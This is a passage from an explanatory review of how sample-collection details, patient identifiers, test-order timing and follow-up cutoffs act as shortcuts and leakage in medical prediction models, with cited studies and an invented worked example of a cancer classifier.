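# Sample-Collection Details and Other Metadata as Shortcuts in Medical Prediction Models

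## Metadata, labels and shortcuts, with a worked example

A medical prediction model uses information about a patient to estimate a health outcome, usually as a probability, such as whether a lump is cancer or whether someone will have a heart attack in the next ten years. Developers train the model on past records with known outcomes, then judge it by how well it predicts the outcomes in records held back from training. Past records also contain traces of how they were collected. If the cancer samples came mostly from operating theatres and the healthy samples from a screening clinic, a model can score well by detecting where each sample was collected, without using anything about cancer. Researchers have found versions of this problem in blood tests, medical images and hospital records.

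A model's label is the outcome that developers train it to predict, such as cancer or no cancer, and its inputs are the information it uses to make the prediction. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction studies, lists "target value" and "response variable" as other names for the label, and "predictor", "feature" and "covariate" as names for an input. Under its definition, an input can describe an individual, such as their age or blood pressure, or a group they belong to, such as a country. The definition doesn't restrict inputs to biology, so a hospital's name can be an input, just as a blood count can.

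The AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the usual measure of how well a model separates people with the outcome from people without it. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does not show why the scores differ.

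### Shortcuts, leakage, confounding and batch effects

Metadata is information about a sample or record other than the clinical measurement itself, such as the collection device, hospital, date or file size. A collection variable is metadata that describes how, where, when or from which tissue or fluid someone took the sample.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but not reliably where the model will be used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird photographs. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can use the background to tell them from landbirds, but it then misclassifies a landbird beside a lake. Training does little to prevent this, because it adjusts the model until its errors on the labelled examples are small, without specifying which inputs to use. According to the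 survey, models tend to depend on a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the intended feature or when the intended feature is noisier. Both conditions are common in medicine. For example, protein levels vary a great deal between people, while every sample in the surgical category has the same entry, "surgical specimen".

Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the label that it could not legitimately have at the time of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In one of their examples, a study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. A patient awaiting a diagnosis is not yet taking these drugs, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who is.

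"Data leakage" also has narrower definitions. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, use the term only when data from the development phase end up in the evaluation. By that definition, the blood-pressure model would have no leakage as long as no patient appeared in both sets. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) object to the broadest usage, arguing that a test set that does not represent the population of interest biases the evaluation but leaks nothing. Collection variables call for the definition that includes illegitimate inputs, because keeping patients apart does not remove a field that gives away the outcome in both sets.

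A shortcut is not always leakage. For example, a doctor running the model knows the hospital's name, but the name can still be a shortcut if the hospital's link to the disease exists only in the training data.

Confounding means that a third factor is associated with both the measurement and the label. Suppose one hospital treats most of the cancer patients in a study and also stores its blood samples for longer, and longer storage raises the level of some protein. The protein will look like a sign of cancer. *A data-driven universal gut microbiome health assessment* lists medication, diet, age and body mass index as factors that could similarly make gut bacteria look like signs of illness if they are unevenly distributed between healthy and ill people. Machine-learning papers often call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", but *Navigating Shortcuts* recommends keeping the word for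 its causal meaning, which avoids confusion.

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples caused by how they were handled or processed. Laboratory conditions, reagent lots and the people doing the work all shift measurements a little. If cancers and controls are spread evenly across batches, these shifts mostly add noise. They become a serious problem when batch is correlated with diagnosis. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) extend this point from high-throughput biology to mammography. They found public mammography datasets in which file details alone predict the label.

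### Two routes into the model

A collection variable can reach a model as a recorded field that the developer includes among the inputs. Goncalves, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Beyond microbial abundance*. They gathered data from 68 studies of the human microbiome, the community of microbes living in and on the body, and trained models to separate diseased people from controls. They kept nine of the studies' 171 metadata variables after dropping empty columns, identifiers, constants and anything with more than 60% of its values missing. The nine include age and sex, but also the device used to collect the sample (nine categories), the sampled body location (seven) and the sequencing method (twelve).

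Each category becomes its own column of zeros and ones. For most of these variables, a missing entry counts as another category, so the model can use even a blank in the record. The team included protocol details because collection and sequencing methods change which microbes a study observes, and a model with this information might correct for that effect. But the model can also use the same column to guess the diagnosis, and training does not distinguish between the two uses.

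The other route is through the measurements themselves, when the model isn't given the collection variable but the way the sample was taken has altered the values it does receive. *Effects of Blood Collection Conditions on Ovarian Cancer Serum Markers* (Thorpe, Duan and colleagues, 2007) documents a clear case. Earlier work had reported that prolactin, a hormone in the blood, detected ovarian cancer with sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 98%. Thorpe's team measured prolactin in women with cancer and in several control groups, and compared blood taken at a clinic visit 1 to 39 days before surgery with blood taken on the day of surgery, after anaesthesia but before any incision. The laboratory processed every group's samples in the same way.

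| Group | Median prolactin, clinic visit (ng/mL) | Median prolactin, day of surgery (ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 9.9 | no samples |
| Surgery, normal ovaries | 15.8 (two women) | 108.1 |
| Surgery, benign ovarian disease | 7.7 | 68.6 |
| Cancer | 10.8 | 99.2 |

Prolactin separated cancer patients from healthy women very well with samples from surgery, but with samples from the clinic the AUC was 0.497, which is chance. The clinic result rests on only 19 cancer samples, but women with normal ovaries provide further evidence that the setting mattered, since their prolactin at surgery was as high as the cancer patients'. In a regression that included both factors, being in surgery added about 93 ng/mL and having cancer added about 2, which was indistinguishable from zero. The high prolactin levels reflected anaesthesia or the stress of an operation.

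Deleting the "collected in surgery" column from such a dataset would not remove that information, because the prolactin levels also reflect it. The two other proteins the team measured, CA 125 and MIF, showed no effect of collection and did distinguish cancer patients from healthy people, so each measurement needs to be checked separately. The same concern applies to every blood test for cancer, including those that analyze platelet RNA.

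Recovering a trace also does not prove that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that decoding the scanner or hospital from a large pretrained imaging model's internal representation does not show that the model's predictions depend on either.

### Why collection and diagnosis become linked

Sample collection matters because it is linked to diagnosis, most commonly through recruitment. Researchers find their cases on hospital wards and their controls somewhere more convenient, because healthy people are mostly not in hospital. *The impact of different preanalytical methods related to CA 15-3 determination*, a systematic review of 18 articles on a blood marker for cancer, found that most of the "healthy subject" controls were volunteers whom the articles did not describe further. Only six articles clearly stated that the controls had no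 history of the disease.

The groups then differ in more than where the samples were taken. *Proteomic Biomarkers for the Detection of Endometrial Cancer*, a review of protein tests for cancer of the womb lining, notes that the disease mainly affects women after the menopause. Yet many of the studies mainly included premenopausal women, and even more studies used healthy women without symptoms as controls. A test developed that way has not been tried on the patients whose diagnosis a doctor would be unsure about.

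Illness also changes how clinicians take samples. Thorpe and colleagues point out that cancer patients often give blood when they already know their diagnosis, after fasting or in surgery. Doctors also order more tests, and more invasive ones, for people they are worried about. These links between illness and sample collection exist in hospitals, not only in the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls them world-induced and contrasts them with sampling-induced links, which arise when the people assembling the data draw cases and controls unevenly. A world-induced link may still hold in the clinic, depending on local habits of care, but there is no reason to expect that of a link created by recruitment.

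Pooling datasets can create a link between scanner and diagnosis that exists in none of them separately. Suppose hospital A contributes 400 samples, 80% of them cancers, and hospital B contributes 400, 20% of them cancers. Each hospital uses only one make of scanner, so the make is useless for diagnosis within either hospital. In the merged set, the rule "scanner A means cancer" is right for 320 cancers and 320 controls, or 80% of the total. Developers routinely pool data for good reasons, chiefly to get enough of it; Toufah and colleagues mention one mammography benchmark that combines images from six sources. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) observes that the literature often treats medical shortcuts as dataset-composition problems of this kind, in which the make-up of the cohort ties a nuisance feature to the label.

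### A worked example

Suppose a research group assembles 1,000 tissue samples to train a cancer classifier. The numbers in this example are invented, but the imbalance in how the samples were collected is plausible, because surgeons remove known tumours while doctors tend to investigate doubtful lumps with a needle.

| | Cancer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical specimen | 450 | 100 |
| Needle biopsy | 50 | 400 |
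| Total | 500 | 500 |

The rule "surgical means cancer" detects 450 of 500 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.90, and wrongly flags 100 of 500 controls, a false positive rate of 0.20. It classifies 450 + 400 = 850 of the 1,000 samples correctly, so its accuracy is 85%.

The AUC takes a little more counting. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to pair a cancer with a control. In 450 × 400 = 180,000 of them the cancer is surgical and the control is a needle biopsy, so the rule ranks the pair correctly. In 50 × 100 = 5,000 it ranks the pair the wrong way round. The remaining 65,000 pairs are ties, since both samples have the same collection type. Counting each tie as half gives 212,500 out of 250,000, or 0.85. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the general result for any yes/no input, which one can write as

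AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2

and here that is (1 + 0.90 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.85. The treatment of ties matters more than one might expect. With no credit for them the figure would be 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and Muschelli found one command in the statistics package Stata that reports this stricter number, while most software gives the half credit. (Accuracy and AUC agree in this example only because the two groups are the same size.)

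Now suppose that the level of a protein follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, that its average is half a standard deviation higher in the cancer group, and that collection does not affect it. The difference between a random cancer patient's level and a random control's then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The probability that this difference is above zero is 0.64, which is the protein's AUC. The protein is a weak but real marker. For comparison, Toufah and colleagues calculate that an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to averages 0.36 standard deviations apart.

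The influence of each input can be compared using the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A surgical specimen multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, and a needle biopsy multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Changing the collection field from needle biopsy to surgical specimen therefore multiplies the odds by 36, which adds about 3.6 to the log-odds. The protein level changes the log-odds by 0.5 per standard deviation, so it would have to change by about seven standard deviations to have the same effect. A range that wide, centered on the average, includes all but roughly one person in 2,000.

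A well-fitted model gives a cancer patient with a needle biopsy and a typical cancer level of the protein a 12% probability of cancer. It gives a healthy person with a surgical specimen and a typical healthy level an 80% probability. A patient with a needle biopsy would get a probability above 50% only if their protein level were more than 4.4 standard deviations above the control average, which almost never happens. The model's AUC on data like these is about 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the collection field alone. A reader who saw only the 0.89 and a description of the protein might well attribute the model's performance to the protein.

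Then a clinic that performs only needle biopsies adopts the rule. Of its next 1,000 patients, 50 have cancer, a prevalence of 5%. No sample is surgical, so the rule calls every patient healthy. It misses all 50 cancers but is right about the other 950 patients, so its accuracy is 95%, ten percentage points higher than in development. The failure shows in the AUC, which is 0.5 because every pair is now a tie.

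The model that includes the protein does slightly better. When the collection field is the same for every patient, the model can rank patients only by the protein, and the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.64. At a cut-off of 50%, this model also misses practically every cancer. A lower cut-off would make the protein more useful, but only a little, because the typical cancer patient scores 12% and the typical healthy patient 10%.

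Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, produced the same pattern with real intensive-care data. They trained a neural network to predict a liver-failure score that doctors calculate directly from bilirubin, a substance in the blood, and included bilirubin as an input. The network reached 97% accuracy on test data. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, it predicted a score of zero in 99.7% of cases, yet its accuracy was still 76.3%, mainly because about that share of the scores in the data were zero. Bilirubin is a clinical measurement rather than a collection variable, but the failure is similar because the network relied almost entirely on one input.

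### When a collection variable is a legitimate input

Some collection variables are acceptable inputs. Whether to keep one usually depends on whether its value is known at the moment of prediction and whether its link to the label will hold where the model is used.

It is easy to get the moment of prediction wrong, because a finished medical record contains everything that happened, in no obvious order. Hagmann and colleagues show this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The standard definition requires organ dysfunction and a suspected or confirmed infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture. When they added "suspected infection" to the inputs of a simple statistical model, the share of the label it could explain rose from 6% to 98%. A system meant to warn doctors before they suspect an infection cannot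 use that input. Quality assessments do cover this problem. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied PROBAST+AI, describes one of the tool's four domains as examining, among other things, whether inputs are available at the time of intended use.

The second test is harder because it requires a forecast. Collins and colleagues say that evaluation data should represent the population in which the model will be used, but developers often don't know what that population will look like or how its clinicians will take samples. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* also points out that scanner, hospital and protocol can be correlated with disease severity and referral patterns, so removing all such information may remove a shortcut, a legitimate signal, or some of both. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging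 whether an input is suitable requires knowledge of the field and depends on the problem, and they ask researchers to justify each one. That seems right, though it relies heavily on researchers being candid about how they obtained their samples.

Whether tissue type is a sensible input depends on the task. Suppose a pathology laboratory wants to decide which incoming biopsies to examine first, and it trains a model on its own consecutive samples. The request form names the tissue, and some tissues turn out malignant more often than others. That link should hold as long as referral habits don't change, so tissue type is a sensible input for this model.

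A model that helps a family doctor choose whom to send for a biopsy cannot use the same field, tissue type, because no tissue has been collected yet. Now suppose a company wants to detect cancer from a blood draw but trains its model on tumour tissue from patients and blood from healthy volunteers. Tissue type is known for these samples and separates the two groups perfectly, but it cannot distinguish future customers with cancer from those without, because all of them will give blood. Deleting the column would not solve the problem. Tumour tissue and blood consist of different kinds of cells with different genes switched on, so the remaining measurements would still differ between the two groups, whether or not the patients had cancer.

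## Collection details, record numbers and test orders used as inputs

Metadata used as an ordinary input is easier to check than metadata that leaves traces in the measurements, because the field appears in the training table. Developers often have a reason for including such fields. Goncalves and colleagues, for example, gave their microbiome models details of sample collection, argued openly for doing so, and measured what those details contributed.

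### Metadata in 68 microbiome studies

The team began with 84 published studies containing 13,897 samples, each labelled "control" or "diseased". They dropped ten studies in which every sample had the same label, since a model could not learn from these to tell the two groups apart. They also dropped studies with fewer than 20 samples and studies in which nearly all samples had the same label. This left 68 studies and 11,208 samples.

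Of the studies' 171 metadata variables, 62 were empty, constant or identifiers, and another 100 had too many missing values. The nine that remained were age, sex, country, antibiotic use, disease category, sampled body location, sample source, collection device and sequencing method. Most exclusions were due to missing data, although the team describes the selection as weighing both missing data and predictive power. The selection steps did not include checking whether a doctor would know each value at the time of prediction.

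The team trained separate models for each study because "control" means something different in each. For example, a control in a study of gut disease has no gut disease, but may have diabetes or cancer. The team split each study's samples at random 30 times, using 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

The first models used only metadata. The best type was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its median AUC across studies was 0.612, slightly below the 0.64 of the invented protein in the worked example. This baseline may still have contained some microbiome information, because many samples had no recorded age and the model filled each gap with the age of the sample whose microbes were most similar. It did significantly better than two versions that estimated age by a standard statistical method.

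The team then added the metadata to the microbial profiles. The benefit depended on how finely the profile grouped the microbes. A profile has 11 numbers at the kingdom level, the broadest grouping, and nearly 31,000 at the species level. For most model types, metadata improved the AUC at the two broadest levels by 0.3 to 0.47 standard deviations of the change across studies, a moderate effect. At the species level, the random forest's gain was not statistically significant.

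The team's explanation is that a few metadata fields have little influence among tens of thousands of microbial ones. Another possibility is that detailed microbial profiles already contain much of what the metadata would add, since age and antibiotics both change the microbiome.

The benefit also varied by disease. At the kingdom level, metadata improved or maintained performance in all 13 neurological studies and all six cancer studies. It made almost no difference in the cardiovascular and lung studies, and performance fell in a few of the 14 gastrointestinal studies. The team attributes some of the declines to missing data. In studies where metadata helped at the kingdom level, 37% of ages were missing on average, compared with 56% in studies where it reduced performance.

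Age and antibiotic use were the most important metadata fields. Collection device, body location, country and sequencing method contributed next to nothing.

### Protocol fields and disease category

The team included protocol fields because a model could use them to correct for differences in method, which is sound in principle. For example, if a swab picks up half as much of some bacterium as a stool tube does, a model that receives the collection device as an input can compare each bacterial count with what is normal for that device.

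The experiment could not test this, however, because each model learned from a single study, and the team notes that researchers would normally sample patients and controls in the same way within a study. A column with the same value for everyone can neither correct a measurement nor reveal the diagnosis. The low importance of the device field is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone pooled the 68 studies. The field would then vary, so it could correct for differences between devices, but it could also indicate which study a sample came from, and so how common disease was in that study. The team suggests pooled data as a future use, and recommends first checking whether metadata is correlated with disease.

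Random splits within a study also preserve any imbalance between patients and controls, because the training and test samples come from the same recruitment. If an Alzheimer's study recruited younger controls, for instance, age would predict the label just as well in the test set. The team explains the importance of age by noting, correctly, that Alzheimer's disease and colorectal cancer become more common with age. But when a study recruits patients and controls separately, the predictive value of age also depends on how closely the researchers matched the groups. Antibiotic use raises the same problem, because a study may have excluded controls who had recently taken antibiotics. The team leaves how metadata affects performance on unseen studies to future work.

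The most suspicious of the nine fields is disease category, which has 22 possible values. If the people who assembled the data entered a disease for each patient and left the field blank for controls, the column would reveal who was a patient and who was a control. Filling the gaps would not remove this information, because the team treated blanks as a separate category. Apicella and colleagues use the term label leakage for cases like this, in which an input maps directly to the correct answer. Goncalves and colleagues do not state how they filled in the field for controls.

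The results roughly limit how many studies the disease-category field could have affected. If the field revealed the label in a study, that study's metadata-only AUC would be about 1.0. The median was 0.612, so this cannot have happened in more than half of the studies. The team also reports an overall figure of just over 62% for the random forest, which appears to be the mean AUC. If a quarter of the studies had an AUC of 1.0 and the rest were at chance, the mean would be 0.625. The results are therefore compatible with a leak in up to about 17 studies, but only if age and antibiotics contributed nothing in the others. It seems more likely that most studies entered the same disease category for everyone, in which case the field could not reveal the label. Repeating the analysis without that field would show whether it affected the results.

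### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

Goncalves and colleagues discarded sample and patient identifiers as irrelevant to prediction. But in the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, a supposedly arbitrary identifier was highly informative about disease. Siemens supplied mammography data from 1,712 women, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on the images and described each with 117 numerical features. Contestants had to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancer and, as a separate task, list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy.

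In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), the winning team of Perlich, Melville and colleagues reported that patient ID numbers fell into separate ranges with very different rates of cancer.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

These counts imply that the number range alone has an AUC of roughly 0.95 for telling patients with cancer from those without. The pattern also held in the contest's test data. Perlich's team suspected that the organizers had merged data from different institutions, such as a screening center with few cancers and a treatment center with many. The organizers later explained that they had combined different time periods to get more cancer cases.

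Rosset, Perlich and colleagues described the mechanism more generally in a second report, *Medical Data Mining* (2009). To protect privacy, data owners replace real identifiers, such as social security numbers, with system-generated numbers. The new numbers carry information about when and where the system recorded the patient, so they act as a collection variable. The order of records in a file can work the same way.

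Using the number range as an input raised the winners' score in the ranking task from 0.0834 to 0.0882 on their own test split. The maximum possible score was 0.1, so this is equivalent to catching about 88% of cancer patients instead of 83% at the same low rate of false alarms. The effect on the list of healthy patients was much larger. The team's models typically placed a cancer patient among the first 200 or so names without the number range, but not until around the 1,100th name with it. The team won with a list of 1,020. No hospital could use this method of listing healthy patients, because the link between the number range and cancer came from how the organizers had assembled the dataset.

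Deleting the patient number would not have been enough, because the image features contained some of the same information about where the images came from. Using only the spots that were not cancer, Perlich's team tried to predict the patient's number range from the 117 image features. They identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with an AUC of 0.75. The team concluded that every contestant's score was probably inflated.

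Rosset's team found a different kind of leak in another 2008 contest, run by INFORMS, a society for operations research. The task was to detect pneumonia that patients had caught in hospital. The pneumonia code could appear in three of the four data tables, so the organizers had to delete it everywhere, which left gaps. A missing diagnosis code combined with a certain value in another field marked many records as definitely positive or definitely negative. The team estimated that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly more than the 0.83 of the runner-up's complete model. Removing the input they had built from the leak didn't change their winning model's score of 0.88, probably because their software had constructed a similar input automatically.

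### The timing of test orders

Test orders record clinicians' decisions about patients, unlike the contest leaks, which were by-products of preparing the data. The standard reference, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. It measured how well 272 types of laboratory test predicted whether the hospitals' records would show the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

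For each patient and type of test, the researchers picked one test from the year at random. They built one model from the test's result, including any flag marking it as abnormally high or low, and another from the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one. Both models also included age, sex and race.

The table shows why timing is informative by comparing patients who had normal white blood cell counts at a worrying time with patients who had abnormal counts at a more ordinary time.

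| Normal result at a worrying time | Three-year survival | Abnormal result at an ordinary time | Three-year survival (low / high result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

A doctor who repeats a blood count within a day usually has a reason to worry, even if the result is normal. Having had a test at all was also associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others common in routine checkups, they were less likely to die. A missing value can be informative for the same reason, as with missing-value indicators in intensive-care data.

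In the usually cited finding, timing predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). These were the tests for which the result, the timing or both improved on age, sex and race in patients who had taken the same test at least twice. Timing's advantage depends heavily on having a repeat test. Among the 210 tests studied in pairs, the best single predictor was the time since the previous test for 76, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. When the researchers used a single test instead of a pair, the result and the hour performed about equally well, with the result the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104.

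Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, and they did not claim that the timing of tests would predict better than their results in a model that also included the patient's diagnoses, drugs and history. They also noted that some laboratory values rise and fall naturally over the day, so the hour of a test can reflect biology as well as hospital routine.

The meaning of a particular hour also depends on local routine. In *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) explain that hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. Tests at other times are more likely to mean that someone was concerned about the patient. A 4 am sample could therefore be routine in one hospital and a sign of an emergency in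 another. In the Boston data, early-morning tests were much more likely to come from inpatients, which partly explained the link between the hour and survival.

Kervezee and colleagues also describe a case where such patterns misled researchers. Blood glucose in critically ill patients seemed to follow a daily rhythm, which one group attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm came at least partly from clinicians measuring sicker patients more often. Most of the effect disappeared when researchers weighted the measurements by time, so that frequent testing no longer counted for more.

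### Measurement patterns in cancer laboratory data

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's performance might depend on testing patterns. The study used 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at one German hospital. A transformer (a type of neural network suited to sequences) used 10 to 30 days of blood results to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within the next 720 days.

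The team took several steps to limit what the model could learn from doctors' suspicions. They used only 39 routine measurements and excluded specialized tests, which doctors tend to order when they suspect something in particular. They averaged repeat measurements from the same day. A separate model filled in every missing value, so the prediction model's inputs did not show which measurements a doctor had ordered. The inputs still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

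To see how useful that remaining information was, the team trained a model on only the number of measurements and the time they spanned. Its mean AUC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model, so it achieved nearly two-thirds of the full model's margin over chance. The team also shuffled which measurement went into which input, so that a sodium value might appear in place of albumin. The amount of testing stayed the same, but the AUC fell to 0.57.

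Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the laboratory values and not merely on how often doctors tested. The shuffling result supports this, since testing frequency alone could not maintain the model's performance. But the drop to 0.57 doesn't show that testing patterns contribute little, because a network can also perform badly when scrambled inputs are unlike anything it has learned from. The two kinds of information probably overlap, since sicker patients have both more abnormal results and more tests. Based on these checks, the laboratory values improve on a baseline that is already fairly strong.

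Timing can also help a model if doctors ordered the tests while already investigating the complication. The team checked for this by excluding complications recorded within 90 days of the last blood result. The AUC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, while the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Some of that fall is unrelated to test ordering, because infections develop quickly and are harder to predict months ahead.

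Performance was weaker elsewhere, with a mean AUC of 0.626 in a US critical-care database and 0.618 in a US myeloma registry. Kidney disease remained fairly predictable, but the AUC for fungal infections fell from 0.75 to 0.56 in the critical-care data. The team points to differences in how hospitals code diagnoses and in their patients, and says that these causes cannot be separated using the available codes. Testing habits presumably differed as well.

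### Follow-up time as a shortcut

The date of a record can become a shortcut even when the risk of disease never changes. The problem arises in models that predict whether something will happen within a set number of years, if the researchers stopped collecting outcomes on a fixed date. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* calls it administrative-cutoff leakage. ("Censoring" means that observation of a patient ends before the outcome is known.)

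Let D be the date of a record and τ the date when outcome collection ends. The longest possible follow-up is then

A = τ − D

and a patient can count as free of the disease for n years only if A is at least n. A patient who develops the disease can count as a case much sooner.

Suppose outcome collection ends in August 2020 and the model predicts breast cancer within five years. A mammogram from August 2017 has only three years of follow-up. If doctors find cancer in 2019, the mammogram counts as a case. If they find nothing by August 2020, the five-year outcome is unknown, so the evaluation leaves the mammogram out. Every mammogram from after August 2015 that remains in the evaluation is therefore a cancer case. A model can score very well on these mammograms by predicting cancer whenever the date is recent, although recent patients are at no greater risk.

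The researchers tested this with 25,511 mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020, when outcome collection originally ended. They first used the date itself as the risk score, so that a later mammogram always counted as higher risk, and got a five-year AUC of 0.96. They then trained a neural network on the images without giving it the date, and its five-year AUC was 0.86. A similar network trained to predict the year from the image had an AUC of 0.83, so the images contained information about the date.

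The team then extended outcome collection to August 2025 and trained the network again on the same images. The results changed considerably.

| | Outcomes to August 2020 | Outcomes to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date alone, two-year AUC | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Date alone, five-year AUC | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Image model, two-year AUC | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Image model, five-year AUC | 0.86 | 0.68 |

With the shorter follow-up, the image model seemed to get better the further ahead it predicted. This is suspicious because distant events are usually harder to predict. For example, Lübberstedt's overall AUC fell from 0.682 at 10 days to 0.644 at 720 days.

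The researchers also compared pairs of mammograms with the same outcome and similar follow-up. A model that doesn't use the date should give the later mammogram the higher risk in about half the pairs. At five years, the original model did so in 58% of pairs and the retrained model in 49%. A figure above half suggests that a model uses the date but doesn't prove it, since the risk of a disease can change over the years.

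In simulations where the inputs contained the date and nothing about risk, a model reached a five-year AUC of 0.73. Reweighting the patients with complete follow-up, a common remedy for censoring, lowered this only to 0.70, because recent patients who stayed healthy had not been followed for long enough to be included, and reweighting cannot add them. Either extending the follow-up or leaving out records from the last five years brought the AUC down to chance.

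Leaving out recent records worked less well in a more realistic simulation, in which a return visit was needed to confirm that a person was healthy. Recent healthy patients then had shorter documented follow-up than older ones. The AUC was 0.81 without correction, 0.63 after excluding recent records and 0.51 after extending follow-up. The researchers therefore recommend that any n-year prediction allow at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest record.

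One check in the cancer laboratory study cannot rule out a date effect, because it uses the same selection that makes the date predictive in the mammography data. About a third of Lübberstedt's test sequences came from patients who were alive but had less than the full 720 days of follow-up. To check that this had not inflated the results, the team kept all the positive cases but only those negatives with complete follow-up. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.764, which they took as reassurance. Any date effect is probably small, because the prediction covers only two years and the records span 26.

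### The disagreement over test orders

Few people would defend using a patient number or a study's end date as an input, but opinion is divided on test orders because they contain real medical information. Agniel and colleagues argue that a test order placed at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and assessment of the patient, which usually aren't recorded anywhere else in a form that a computer can use. They warn that researchers who treat such patterns as noise lose valuable information. Lübberstedt and colleagues likewise regard the availability and timing of tests as part of the signal. Rosset and colleagues, who took a strict view of leakage in the contests, accept that an input need not be a cause of the disease, provided that it is legitimately useful for prediction.

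The objection to using test orders as inputs is that the doctor who ordered the test already knows that they were worried. If a model raises a patient's risk score mainly because of that order, the score mostly reflects the doctor's own judgement. A sepsis alert triggered by a doctor's blood culture order has this problem. The same score could still be useful to someone who does not know the patient, so much of the disagreement depends on who will use the prediction. Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use ordering patterns to estimate life expectancy or costs, and that researchers could use them when a database contains the orders but not the results.

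Changes in ordering habits can also make a model's predictions wrong. Suppose a hospital tests 100 patients at 4 am because staff are worried about them, and 15 die within three years. A model learns to associate a 4 am test with a 15% risk. The hospital then moves its routine blood tests to 4 am, adding 400 stable patients, of whom 20 die. The true risk for a 4 am test is now 35 in 500, or 7%, but the model still predicts 15%. The error comes from the new schedule, not from any change in the patients' health or in how informative the laboratory results are.

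Screening and testing practices do change. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which new diagnoses linked to depression rose sharply once clinics had a financial reason to screen for it. They also mention campaigns in more than a dozen countries to reduce unnecessary tests. They accept that a model using ordering patterns might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and that developers would need to update it as practice changed. If doctors ordered fewer tests for patients with low scores from the model, that could also change the patterns it had learned from.

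Test orders can be reasonable inputs for a model that is used in only one hospital, serves people other than the ordering doctor and gets regular updates. They are much harder to justify in a model meant to help that doctor or to work in other hospitals. Either way, developers should report how well the model performs with only the timing and number of tests, as Lübberstedt's team did, so users can see how much of its accuracy could come from clinicians' existing concerns.

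## Traces of collection in blood, saliva and DNA measurements

Collection can change the sample itself, as with prolactin in Thorpe's ovarian cancer study, and deleting a metadata column does not reverse that change. Newer molecular tests measure thousands of genes or DNA fragments at once rather than a single hormone, so even if handling shifts each one only slightly, a model can use the combined pattern to identify where a sample came from.

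### How handling changes a sample

Cell-free DNA consists of short DNA fragments in plasma, the liquid part of blood. In a cancer patient, a small share of these fragments comes from the tumour. Clinics often draw blood into tubes containing EDTA, which prevents clotting, and a laboratory later separates the plasma from the blood cells. Until then, white blood cells in the tube gradually break open and release their DNA into the plasma.

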